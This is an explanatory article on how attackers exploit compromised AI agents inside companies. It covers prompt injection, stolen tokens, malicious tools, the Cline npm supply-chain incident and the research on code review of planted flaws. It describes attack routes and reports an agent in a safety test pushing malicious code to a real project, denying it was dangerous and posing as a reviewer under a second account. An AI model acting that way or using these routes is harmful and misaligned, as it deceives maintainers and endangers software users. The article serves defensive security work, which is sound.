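# What attackers can do with a compromised AI agent inside a company: tampered code, false approvals, falsified reports and hidden data theft

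## What is a compromised agent, and what does the attacker gain?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a code repository, a database or an email account. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent looks something up, acts on what it finds, reads the result and carries on, often with nobody checking the individual steps. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists three possible uses inside companies: office work such as managing calendars and drafting policy documents, the analysis of security data, and the development and release of software.

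A compromised agent is one whose actions an attacker influences through its inputs, tools, credentials, host machine or training. The attacker can then use the accounts, credentials and permissions the agent has for its work.

A hypothetical software company has a support assistant that reads customer tickets. When a ticket describes a bug, the assistant edits the code and proposes a fix. When a customer changes plan or gets a refund, it updates the sales database. It also messages customers and staff about this work. The assistant is useful because it can do all of these tasks, and most of the risks described below come from that range.

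Attackers also use their own AI models to automate reconnaissance and develop attack tools, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency. An attacker's own agent starts outside the company and has to break in, whereas the support assistant is already inside with a working login. Agents can also do damage without an attacker. An August notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an assistant that removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list to get its user into a class.

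### Tool calls, tokens and accounts

A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it turns some of that text into actions. The model writes a request in an agreed format, known as a tool call, and the software passes it to another program, usually through an API (an interface through which one program requests data or actions from another). The result comes back as text, which the model reads before writing its next request.

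Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), points out that the model picks a tool based on a free-text description written by the tool's supplier. The customer's ticket, the tool's description and the database's answer all reach the model together as text.

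The program that receives an agent's request usually accepts it because it comes with an access token, a digital credential that lets its holder use a service without logging in again. Many of these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that a bearer token or a fixed API key proves nothing about who is using it, and that companies often leave both unprotected in configuration files and logs.

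Tokens differ in what they allow. Write access lets an agent change things such as code, records or settings, not just read them. Microsoft advises developers to let an agent draft emails freely but to require policy checks, and often a person's approval, before it sends one.

Agents also differ in whose authority they act under. With delegated access, an agent acts for a signed-in user and can reach only what that user can reach. Microsoft does this by issuing a token that carries both the agent's identity and the user's permissions. An agent can also act under its own authority, as a background process with no user present, and Microsoft also offers agents their own user accounts, with a mailbox and a calendar. Some employees instead give an agent their password or run it under their own login on a laptop, and the services it uses may then have no way to tell the agent from the employee.

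An attacker gains more from some of these arrangements than from others. If the support assistant acts as one junior employee, an attacker who compromises it gets that employee's access. If it has its own account and serves forty people, that account probably needs access to everything any of them might ask for. Goel (2026) points out in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* that staff can then use the agent to fetch material they could not open themselves, and so can anyone who takes over one of their accounts.

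### Routes to compromise

The easiest way to compromise an agent is to write something it will read. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for planting instructions in content that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. The paper showed that a stranger could attack remotely, with no access to the system, and demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. An attacker could plant instructions for the support assistant through the ticket form, which is open to every customer.

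An attacker can also compromise an agent through a malicious tool. Someone at the company installs what looks like a useful add-on, the agent selects it during a task, and the tool's code runs. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) stress in *MalTool* that such a tool inherits the agent's own access to the file system, including its memory and any stored credentials. An attacker can also get in through a software library that a legitimate tool depends on. Vetting tools gives limited protection, because MCP requires no cryptographic proof of who runs a tool server, and Shen and colleagues list tools that change their behaviour after a company has audited them.

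*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, uses a hypothetical scenario close to the running example to illustrate the risk. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component used by a company's ticket-handling agent. Because the agent's permissions were checked only once, at start-up, the attacker can invoke account-management functions, and from there moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

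An attacker who steals an agent's token can use it without sending the model a request, so training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this attack. The Australian Signals Directorate lists tokens that never change, tokens shared by several agents, and poor storage as conditions that make theft easy.

An attacker who controls the host machine, the laptop or server on which the agent runs, gains much the same thing and more. Goel uses the term ambient authority for the credentials, network connections and system privileges present in an agent's surroundings, which any command the agent runs can use whether or not the task requires them. An intruder on the machine can use these directly, or can change what the agent reads so that the agent uses them on the intruder's behalf.

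Finally, an attacker who corrupts a model's training data can bias the decisions of every agent built on that model. The company could then inspect its tickets, tools and tokens and find nothing wrong with them.

Some of these routes are more dependable than others. Planting instructions takes almost no effort, but the model may ignore them, while a stolen token works until somebody revokes it.

### Why the model mistakes data for instructions

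Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Engineers solved that problem by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database cannot read the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that no such fix is available for language models. A model predicts what comes next in a single stream of text and has no internal distinction between commands and input.

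Developers wrap each stretch of text in labels that give its source, such as the developer, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on those labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on an ordinary conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with an average score of 85%, and with 83% when all the labels were removed. When label and style conflicted, the classifier's scores followed the style.

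The detailed case study uses one fairly small open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. They also found that, across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the classifier measured the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% when it measured the most.

Agents do not obey every ticket that gives them orders. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a standard planted instruction, and all but one of the models followed it at most 2% of the time (the exception, gpt-oss-20b, did so 26% of the time). They attribute this to models having memorised what familiar attacks look like, which gives much less protection against new attacks, where the model would need to know whose words it was reading. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model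 Vulnerabilities* (2026) is consistent with this. It describes labels and separators as useful engineering practice that creates no hard security boundary, and treats stronger separation as an open research problem.

### The confused deputy

The weakness becomes serious once the model has authority to misuse. Computer scientists use the term "confused deputy" for a trusted program that can be tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which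 was in the same directory, and the compiler wrote over it, destroying the billing information.

Hardy could not find a faulty line in the compiler's code, which had been correct until somebody gave the compiler its extra permission. He thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from both the company and the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using for which file. He proposed replacing general permissions with specific ones that each identify a file and authorise its use.

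The support assistant has the same problem as the compiler, in a worse form. It acts with the company's authority while reading text from anyone who files a ticket. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. A programmer can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a model's confusion comes from how it processes text, so the designer has to assume it will sometimes happen and limit the damage it can do.

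The trick also works with a plain request, without hidden text. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access. An employee outside the IT department asks it to apply a patch and delete the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it and nothing checks who is asking.

### What the permissions are worth

The attacker can therefore gain at most what the agent is able to do. David C advises designers to imagine the worst that could happen if they gave the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. A planted instruction may achieve far less than that worst case, while a stolen token can give the attacker access to everything the token covers.

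Goel ran a small experiment to test how readily an agent uses authority it should leave alone. He gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, for reading files, writing files, running system commands, making web requests and running software pipelines. He then tested it in four situations, ten times each, without defences. The agent behaved unsafely in 90% of runs where repository files contained planted instructions, and in every run where the commands it ran could reach credentials. Even with no attacker, it used the powerful command tool in 40% of runs for jobs that needed only file access. Goel designed the situations to expose risks and ran each only ten times, so the results cannot give a rate for real companies. They do show that an agent can use authority its task does not require.

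It is also hard to tell from an agent's list of permissions how much an attacker could gain. An agent that can only edit code may be able to trigger an automated pipeline that tests and releases it, and Goel notes that such pipelines often hold production credentials the agent was never meant to have. Other agents and people may also act on the agent's output. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an attacker compromises a minor tool belonging to a procurement agent and inherits the agent's rights over contracts and payments. The attacker also benefits from the trust other agents have come to place in the procurement agent's output.

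The support assistant's permissions correspond roughly to the harms below. A backdoor here is a deliberately planted flaw or hidden function that gives an attacker access later.

| What the assistant may do | What an attacker could do with it | Harm | Property lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit code and propose changes | Add a backdoor to the company's product | Tampered code | Integrity |
| Send messages as a trusted colleague, or sign off refunds and code changes | Obtain or grant a sign-off that no entitled person intended | False approval | Integrity |
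| Write to the sales database | Alter the records from which dashboards calculate revenue | Falsified report | Integrity |
| Read tickets and customer records, and send messages or call outside services | Copy the records out of the company | Data theft | Confidentiality |

Confidentiality means only authorised people can read something, and integrity means only authorised people can change it. Security textbooks add availability, which means systems work when people need them. Hu and colleagues sort thirteen things a malicious tool might do under these headings. Four of them attack availability, for example by encrypting files or overloading processors. A company soon notices when its files stop opening, but it may not notice a changed sales figure for months.

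Unlike the other three harms, data theft requires two permissions, one to read the data and one to get it out. The second can be as ordinary as permission to reply to a support ticket. In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, written for the security vendor Trend Micro, Park shows a support agent copying authentication tokens from a company database into a ticket's public comment thread. The agent used its own service account and approved tools.

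Taking away write access does not remove every integrity problem either. Greshake and colleagues found that planted text could make a model misreport the material it was summarising. A support assistant that cannot change the sales database could still give a manager the wrong total.

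## How can a hijacked coding agent tamper with a company's software?

Before companies gave AI agents access to their code, an attacker could get a backdoor into other people's software by winning the trust of whoever maintained it. The best-documented case is xz Utils, a free compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending the project small, useful improvements. Other accounts, which investigators suspect belonged to the same operation, complained that the tool's only maintainer, an overworked volunteer named Lasse Collin, was slow and should take on help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in February and March 2024, published two versions with a backdoor that would let its owner run commands on affected machines through their remote-login software.

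Code review did not catch the xz backdoor. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it while running database tests, when he noticed that remote logins took about half a second longer than usual and traced the delay to xz. By then the two backdoored versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux. Most of the backdoor was in the public source, but the part that switched it on was only in the packaged releases, so anyone reading the source alone would have missed that part.

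Jia Tan worked honestly on XZ Utils for more than two years to earn the trust needed to plant a backdoor in it. A company may give a coding agent write access the day the agent is installed, so an attacker who hijacks it can tamper with the code without first earning that trust.

### From commit to release

The hypothetical software company keeps its code in a repository, which stores every version of every file. A developer or the support assistant edits files and records the change as a commit. The author then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change into the main version of the code. A colleague or a review agent normally reads the change before accepting it, though reviewers miss some planted flaws.

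Most projects automate the steps after a merge with workflows. These are scripts that the hosting service runs when a developer merges a change, when a user files an issue (a bug report or request), or at a set time. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, this system is called GitHub Actions. One workflow tests the code, another turns it into an installable package, and another uploads the package to a public registry such as npm, which distributes JavaScript software. The upload requires a publishing token. Users' computers then download the new version, often automatically.

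Agents now work at nearly every point on this path. Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Actions, an add-on that runs the company's Claude model inside workflows, can sort issues, review pull requests and write code. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) reports that by default it has read and write access to a repository's code, issues, pull requests, discussions and workflow files. Access to workflow files is at least as valuable to an attacker as access to code, because workflows determine what goes into the package and which secrets the build can use. An agent in a developer's workspace may also have access to the developer's own token.

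An attacker who hijacks a coding agent can gain quite different things, and a company has to look for each in a different place.

| Outcome | Where the malicious code is | What a check of the source shows | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the source | In the repository and every release built from it | The backdoor, if the reader recognises it | Removing the code and replacing every affected release |
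| Tampered release, clean source | Only in the published package | Nothing wrong | Withdrawing the package and publishing a clean one |
| Stolen publishing credentials | Nowhere yet | Nothing wrong | Revoking the credentials |

A backdoor in the source code lasts longest because each new version includes it, but anyone with access can inspect the commit that added it. A stolen credential leaves no trace in the code, and the thief can wait weeks before using it.

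In August 2025, Trail of Bits showed in *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* that a malicious issue could lead GitHub's coding agent to add a backdoor to a pull request. It ran the demonstration on its own test project. The best-documented real attack worked differently.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installs. It comes as a code editor extension and as a separate command-line program, which the company distributes through npm. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) traces the incident to 21 December 2025, when the team added a workflow that ran Claude on every new GitHub issue. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run system commands.

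The issue-sorting agent could read the repository and write to issues, but it could not push code and had no publishing tokens. However, GitHub lets all the workflows in a repository share a cache, a store of files that speeds up builds. A nightly workflow that published test versions used the same cache and had publishing tokens. Someone who controlled the agent could get those tokens by tampering with the cache.

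Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found the flaw in late December. His account, *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), reports that the tokens for publishing nightly test versions were as powerful as the ones for production. npm ties a token to a package, and the editor marketplaces tie theirs to a publisher. Cline used the same package and publisher for both versions, so anyone who stole a nightly token could publish a production version.

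Khan reported all this to Cline on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He tried again on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only an automatic ticket number. On 9 February he published his findings. Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and started replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. The npm management page that staff used to check their work showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. The next day an anonymous sender told Khan that they held working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which wrongly replied on 11 February that it had revoked every old token.

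At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only change besides the version number was that installing the package also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands, read files and browse the web. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., about eight hours later, and revoked the right token.

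Outsiders had noticed much sooner. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* reproduces an alert from StepSecurity, which monitors npm and flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. StepSecurity estimated that the release was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, The Hacker News (2026) reported in February. That figure is plausible because, according to another security firm, Socket, the package usually gets around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. Some downloads come from automated systems, so probably fewer than 4,000 people were affected.

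Cline says the attacker did not compromise its source repository, VS Code extension or JetBrains plugin, or reach any user data. To check, it matched every editor extension it had released since 21 December to a tagged version of the source and an authorised build. It also compared the npm packages file by file with the code they should have come from, and traced each commit on the main branch to a team member or a reviewed contribution. Cline carried out these checks itself, and it had already been wrong once about its tokens. But the source and the packages are public, so others can repeat much of the comparison.

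The company also says that nobody received malicious code, which is more debatable. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists the release as containing malicious code but describes OpenClaw itself as non-malicious. Both can be true of a legitimate program installed without its user's consent. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs judged the overall impact low, partly because the installation did not start OpenClaw's background service. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) presents the choice of payload as more serious. An intruder who could send instructions to an agent with command and file access would have little need for custom malware, although nobody used OpenClaw that way here. Snyk also notes that the same attack could have delivered a backdoored editor extension to millions of developers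 who had automatic updates on.

Cline lost a publishing credential and then suffered a tampered release, though its source code stayed clean. Reviewing every pull request correctly that winter would not have prevented either incident.

In response, Cline removed its AI issue-sorting workflows and says any future ones will have read-only access and be unable to run commands. Workflows that handle publishing credentials no longer use the shared cache. Staff replacing a credential must now test that the old one has stopped working. Cline has also stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and each new version carries a signed record that ties it to a particular commit and build. If someone outside published a package with a stolen token, the missing record would expose it, provided that users noticed. The record would help less against a package that Cline's own workflow had built from tampered components,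 so the cache change is at least as important.

### When did the attack begin?

Snyk writes that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure, but other evidence indicates that the attack began earlier. Snyk's timeline would mean that the disclosure gave the attacker the idea and that Cline didn't clean up in time.

Khan had been watching Cline's public build records since reporting the flaw. Between 31 January and 3 February he saw unusual failures in the nightly workflow, of the kind his own published research tool for cache tampering produces. Snyk's timeline also includes these failures but does not establish who caused them. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reports using an AI investigation tool to search a public archive of GitHub activity and recovering a deleted issue. Someone had opened it on 28 January (UTC), twelve days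 before the disclosure, and closed it about five minutes later. The issue closely resembled tests that Khan had run on a copy of Cline's repository, which was public at the time. Bargury thinks the attacker found the method there.

Someone most likely attacked the workflow in late January, took the npm token then or soon after, and first used it visibly on 17 February. This is partly inference, because Cline gives no date for the theft and no public evidence links the account behind the January issue to the person who published version 2.3.0, although Khan presumes a connection.

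Bargury is confident that the account belonged to a bug hunter, someone who looks for security flaws in the hope of a reward. The account had also probed a repository that the software company New Relic had set up for such tests, and the eventual payload was harmless. The anonymous message to Khan is also consistent with this explanation. But a bug hunter would ordinarily report a working token to its owner rather than push an unauthorised package to thousands of machines, so the motive remains uncertain.

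If the January date is right, Khan's public disclosure did not cause the first attack, which happened almost four weeks after Cline received his private report.

### Flaws that researchers reported first

RyotaK, a researcher at the Japanese security company GMO Flatt Security, found a way into repositories that used Anthropic's GitHub action. The action was supposed to respond only to people with write access to the repository, but its check also let through every GitHub App, a type of automated account, on the assumption that administrators had installed it. Anyone can create a GitHub App and use it to open an issue on a public repository.

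An outsider who got past the check could plant instructions for Claude and obtain credentials that could be exchanged for write access to the repository's code and workflows. Anthropic's own repository for the action ran a similar workflow, so an attacker could have altered the action itself, and the change would have spread to the projects that depended on it.

RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later by stopping GitHub Apps from triggering the action by default. Anthropic finished fixing related problems in April. Among other changes, the action now ignores issues and comments edited after the workflow started, and removes secrets from the environment of the commands Claude runs. Version 1.0.94 contains the fixes. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that there was no public sign that anyone had used this route against a live target, and RyotaK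 had demonstrated it only in his own test repositories.

RyotaK also found a problem that existed even when the check worked. Anthropic's example workflow for sorting issues included a setting that let any GitHub user start the agent. Anthropic's documentation described the setting as risky, but many projects copied the example, and secrets could leak through text the agent posted publicly. Cline's workflow had the same setting. RyotaK recommends not using it, even with narrow permissions, because he has reported around 50 separate ways to get past Claude Code's permission system and run commands.

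Orca Security, a cloud security company, found a similar weakness in GitHub Codespaces and named it RoguePilot. Codespaces gives developers a ready-made cloud workspace with GitHub's Copilot assistant built in. When a developer opens a workspace from an issue, Copilot receives the issue's text as its first prompt. An attacker only needed permission to file issues and pull requests, but had to wait for a developer to open a workspace from the right issue. Planted instructions could then make Copilot leak the workspace's access token, which can usually be used to read and change the repository. Orca's researchers used the token to take over a repository. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, patched the flaw after Orca reported it privately, according to The Hacker News.

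Months after the Cline incident, OpenAI still had a similar arrangement, using its coding agent, Codex, to label incoming issues in the Codex repository. Worty and Madder (2026) report in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that they started with a planted instruction to that agent, broke out of the sandbox meant to contain it, and gained control over what OpenAI could publish as its official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month. The two published in November with OpenAI's permission and had begun working together only six months earlier, so the weakness was still there well after Cline's post-mortem.

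Worty and Madder work for Depi, which sells the scanning product that first flagged the problem, so they have a commercial interest in making it sound dramatic. Still, Depi's customers saw the alert before the researchers investigated it and dismissed it as a false positive because they couldn't believe Codex would be vulnerable, which suggests how little the lesson had spread.

In each of these cases, the agent was mainly a way to reach credentials and never had to write a backdoor. The later steps of the attacks used methods that predate coding agents. Snyk compares the Cline attack with one in December 2024 on Ultralytics, a maker of image-recognition software, in which attackers exploited a badly configured build workflow to publish malicious packages. The Ultralytics attackers used code to get in, while the Cline attack required only a sentence in an issue title.

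### Has a hijacked agent put a backdoor in a company's source?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that any attacker has hijacked a company's agent and used it to commit a backdoor to the company's own source code.

The closest public case concerns an open-source program that trades cryptocurrency automatically. Pezo's *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* describes a commit of 28 February 2026 that lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author. The commit added a dependency, an outside package that the program needs to run. The package was presented as a data-checking tool, but it collected secrets from the machine, which gave attackers a way into users' crypto wallets. An AI agent therefore helped add malicious code to a project's source, but the co-author credit doesn't establish that anyone had hijacked the agent. A model might pick a malicious package because its name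 and description look right, or because the person using the model asked for it.

In another campaign from the same month, the attacker used their own agent. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) documents an autonomous bot that spent a week attacking the build workflows of large open-source projects, including some run by Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. The bot stole a token with write access from one of the most popular repositories on GitHub. It also tried to hijack a Claude-based code reviewer by planting instructions in a configuration file, but Claude recognised the attempt and refused.

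The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred. Attackers may not bother tampering with source code when a stolen token lets them reach users faster and without a reviewer's approval. A well-made backdoor is also hard to find. The xz backdoor was publicly available for about five weeks before Freund noticed a slow login, and far fewer people can inspect a private company's code.

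An accident in July 2026 showed how an agent might tamper with a company's software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing several models' hacking skills on a simulated company network. It had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 searched online for a way to finish its task and chose a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It sent the project a pull request containing malicious code. Nobody had hijacked the agent or told it to deceive anyone.

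During testing, Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get a backdoor into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). Its pull request included a working bug fix, and the agent replaced the malicious part twice after people objected to it. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was dangerous, the agent denied this and used a second account to pose as a reviewer who had found nothing wrong. The maintainer refused the change. AISI found out separately, when its security monitoring flagged traffic leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. It shut down the tests within an hour and has since begun adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a run.

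The agent's false identities and pressure on a maintainer resemble the xz Utils attack, but its campaign took a day and a half instead of years. AISI says that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on people being vigilant. The agent was an outsider with no permission to merge code, whereas a company's own coding agent would start with an account its colleagues know and a history of useful commits.

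## Would code review notice a planted flaw?

Capable reviewers catch most planted flaws. In an October 2026 test, three AI reviewers each stopped between 85% and 91% of them. Many agent-written changes get a much lighter review, and the records often don't show whether a person read them.

Suppose an attacker hijacks the support assistant and has it propose a real bug fix that also contains a security flaw. A colleague or a review agent would have to spot the flaw before accepting the change.

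### Why a deliberate flaw looks like a mistake

A reviewer sees the code but not the author's reasons for writing it that way, and the author's description of the code can be persuasive and wrong. Many serious vulnerabilities come from one missing check. For example, a program might copy incoming data into memory without checking that it fits, so an oversized input overwrites whatever is next to it. The code is the same whether a programmer in a hurry left the check out by accident or an attacker left it out on purpose.

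Coding agents also produce many unintentional flaws. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) ran a static analyser, which searches code for risky patterns, on 675 security-related pull requests that agents wrote. It found at least one new problem in 104 of them, or 15.4%. A warning doesn't prove that anyone could exploit the code, and a company could hardly investigate every one as possible sabotage.

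Code with a planted flaw can still pass its tests, because tests only check behaviour that developers thought to check. A test of a login page confirms that the right password works and a wrong one fails, but it doesn't try the secret password that an attacker has added. Many large projects also use fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes, but a secret password doesn't cause a crash. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) concludes that the usual automated checks cannot detect backdoors of this kind.

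The record of a passing test is sometimes wrong. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes twelve weeks of development with coding agents at Manji's London start-up, Bashi AI. On 1 October a merge script recorded four changes as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and the fourth had not been tested before the merge. Later that month, a test that had passed in the company's automated system failed three of the five times an engineer ran it on their own machine.

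### How much human review does agent-written code get?

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub projects, from the public AIDev dataset. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, and agents alone reviewed another 22.7%. A person visibly took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%.

These figures count only written comments, so a change that a maintainer reads carefully and approves without comment counts as unreviewed. The sample also includes proposals that nobody merged. When Duma and colleagues compared agent-written and human-written pull requests within the same projects, people took part at almost the same rate (30.1% and 30.8%), so the low overall figure partly reflects which projects use agents most. The content of the comments differed more. About a quarter of the human comments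 on agent-written changes were instructions to an AI agent, compared with under 2% on human-written ones.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) misquotes the result, giving 61.4% as the share of agent pull requests without human review. That figure is the share without any review, and the share with no recorded human involvement is 84%.

The figures also vary widely between products. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) used the same 33,596 pull requests and found review records for 5.4% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 51.2% of those from GitHub Copilot. Codex wrote nearly two thirds of the sample, which lowers the overall figure. Kraishan presents these percentages as data coverage, so they don't measure how often pull requests were reviewed.

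The figures in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), which also draws on AIDev, seem to contradict all this, but they almost certainly measure something different. Among 11,048 closed agent pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), only 1,249 had no human comment. The other 9,799 had at least one, far more than the 5,350 with human participation that Duma and colleagues found in their larger sample. The 9,799 probably include pull requests where the only human comments were general discussion, including remarks by the person who started the agent.

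Code review practice has also changed since 2025. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected full project histories and looked only at merged changes. In mid-2025, more than half of agent-written changes had received no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the roughly 14% for human-written changes. If that holds more widely, figures from 2025 understate how often people now review agent-written changes.

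How often agent-written changes get independent review depends on whether the agent or the developer who started it counts as the author. Averaged across projects and over the whole period, that developer was the only person involved in reviewing 40.1% of agent-written changes, and someone else took part in another 25.4%. For human-written changes, someone other than the author took part in 48%. An independent human therefore reviewed about 66% of agent-written changes if the agent is the author, which is above the human rate, but only 25% if the agent is a tool, which is about half the human rate. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

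For a hijacked agent, the more generous count makes more sense, because the attacker doesn't control the developer who started the agent, and that developer can review its work independently. This only helps if they read the code, and some evidence suggests that reviewers read less closely over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The change tracked each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, so better agents probably don't explain the rise in approvals. More changes may be getting a review while each review gets less attention.

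A formal approval may not mean that a person looked at the change. From 3 October, all 263 changes that people and their agents merged into Bashi AI's main code had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval came from an AI agent using the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji made some of those decisions himself and left others to the agent, but he kept no record of which were which. One of his two engineers reported usually reading much of a change but not every line, while review agents read it, ran the tests and drafted the review. Both engineers thought review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data.

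### Review agents on real historical flaws

If people increasingly leave line-by-line code review to AI, it matters how well AI does it. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents SecPRBench, a test built from 265 real changes that accidentally introduced vulnerabilities into nine widely used projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. A review agent gets the change, its description and the project's code, with no hint about what is wrong.

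To confirm that each change introduced its flaw, the researchers mostly took an input that triggers the flaw and ran it on the code before the change, after the change and after the later repair. The flaw had to appear only in the second version. Automatic checks settled 217 cases and people judged the other 48.

A separate AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores the reviews. It first lists three to six conditions that distinguish the known flaw from similar bugs, then checks whether the review describes a flaw that meets them and whether that flaw is present in the code under review. A reviewer that points to the right line but gives the wrong explanation gets no credit. Opus 5.5 was also one of the models under test, which could have biased the scores, but a second AI judge agreed with it on 96.9% of verdicts.

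The best of the eight models, Grok 4.6, found 78.1% of the flaws. GPT-6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found between 74% and 76%, and their differences from Grok were not statistically significant. The weakest, MiniMax M3, found 32.5%.

In 68% of the misses, the reviewer flagged a file that contained the flaw but reported a different problem. For example, a nine-line change to curl, a tool for transferring data, made the program use memory after releasing it. All eight models flagged the right file, but four reported that the program never released the memory, which is nearly the opposite mistake, and the three GPT models reported a logic error. A careful developer might still find the real flaw after a wrong diagnosis, but they might also fix something else and merge the change.

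SecPRBench gives no usable false-alarm rate. Each change has a companion version that includes the later repair. The scoring model never credited a reviewer with finding the original flaw in the repaired version, but the scoring rules give no credit for a flaw that is no longer in the code, so a reviewer could wrongly report it without the report counting as a false alarm. More than nine in ten of the non-empty reviews of repaired code still named a file involved in the original flaw. Yang and colleagues say their results don't measure how often reviewers object to harmless code.

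Specialized security tools had mixed effects. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate by 8.3 points compared with the ordinary Codex program, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code software raised Opus 5.5's rate by 7.7 points, but it cost about ten times as much and gave developers more findings to read.

The scores probably understate how well these models do on everyday mistakes. Every flaw in the set had already got past its project's own checks, so the set leaves out the easy ones that reviewers caught. The 265 merges, mostly in much-studied software, also show that ordinary review lets serious flaws through even when nobody is trying to deceive the reviewers.

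### Running the code to expose a backdoor

A company can also run the changed code and watch what it does. Kokkonis and colleagues built a tool for this called Lily. It monitors system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. A backdoor that gives an attacker control of a machine has to make such requests.

Lily fuzzes the new version of a program for ten minutes and records which kinds of system call each input triggers. It compares each combination of calls with those the new version produces on inputs saved from earlier checks. If a combination is not among those, Lily runs the same input on the old version. It raises an alarm only if the old version behaves differently, because then the change to the program must have caused the new behaviour.

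One test case was vsFTPd, a file-transfer server. In 2011 attackers replaced its official download with a version that gave remote control of the machine to anyone who entered a particular pair of characters in the username. The infected release differed from the previous one by 1,407 lines. Lily's report narrowed these down to seven, which a person could check in a few minutes.

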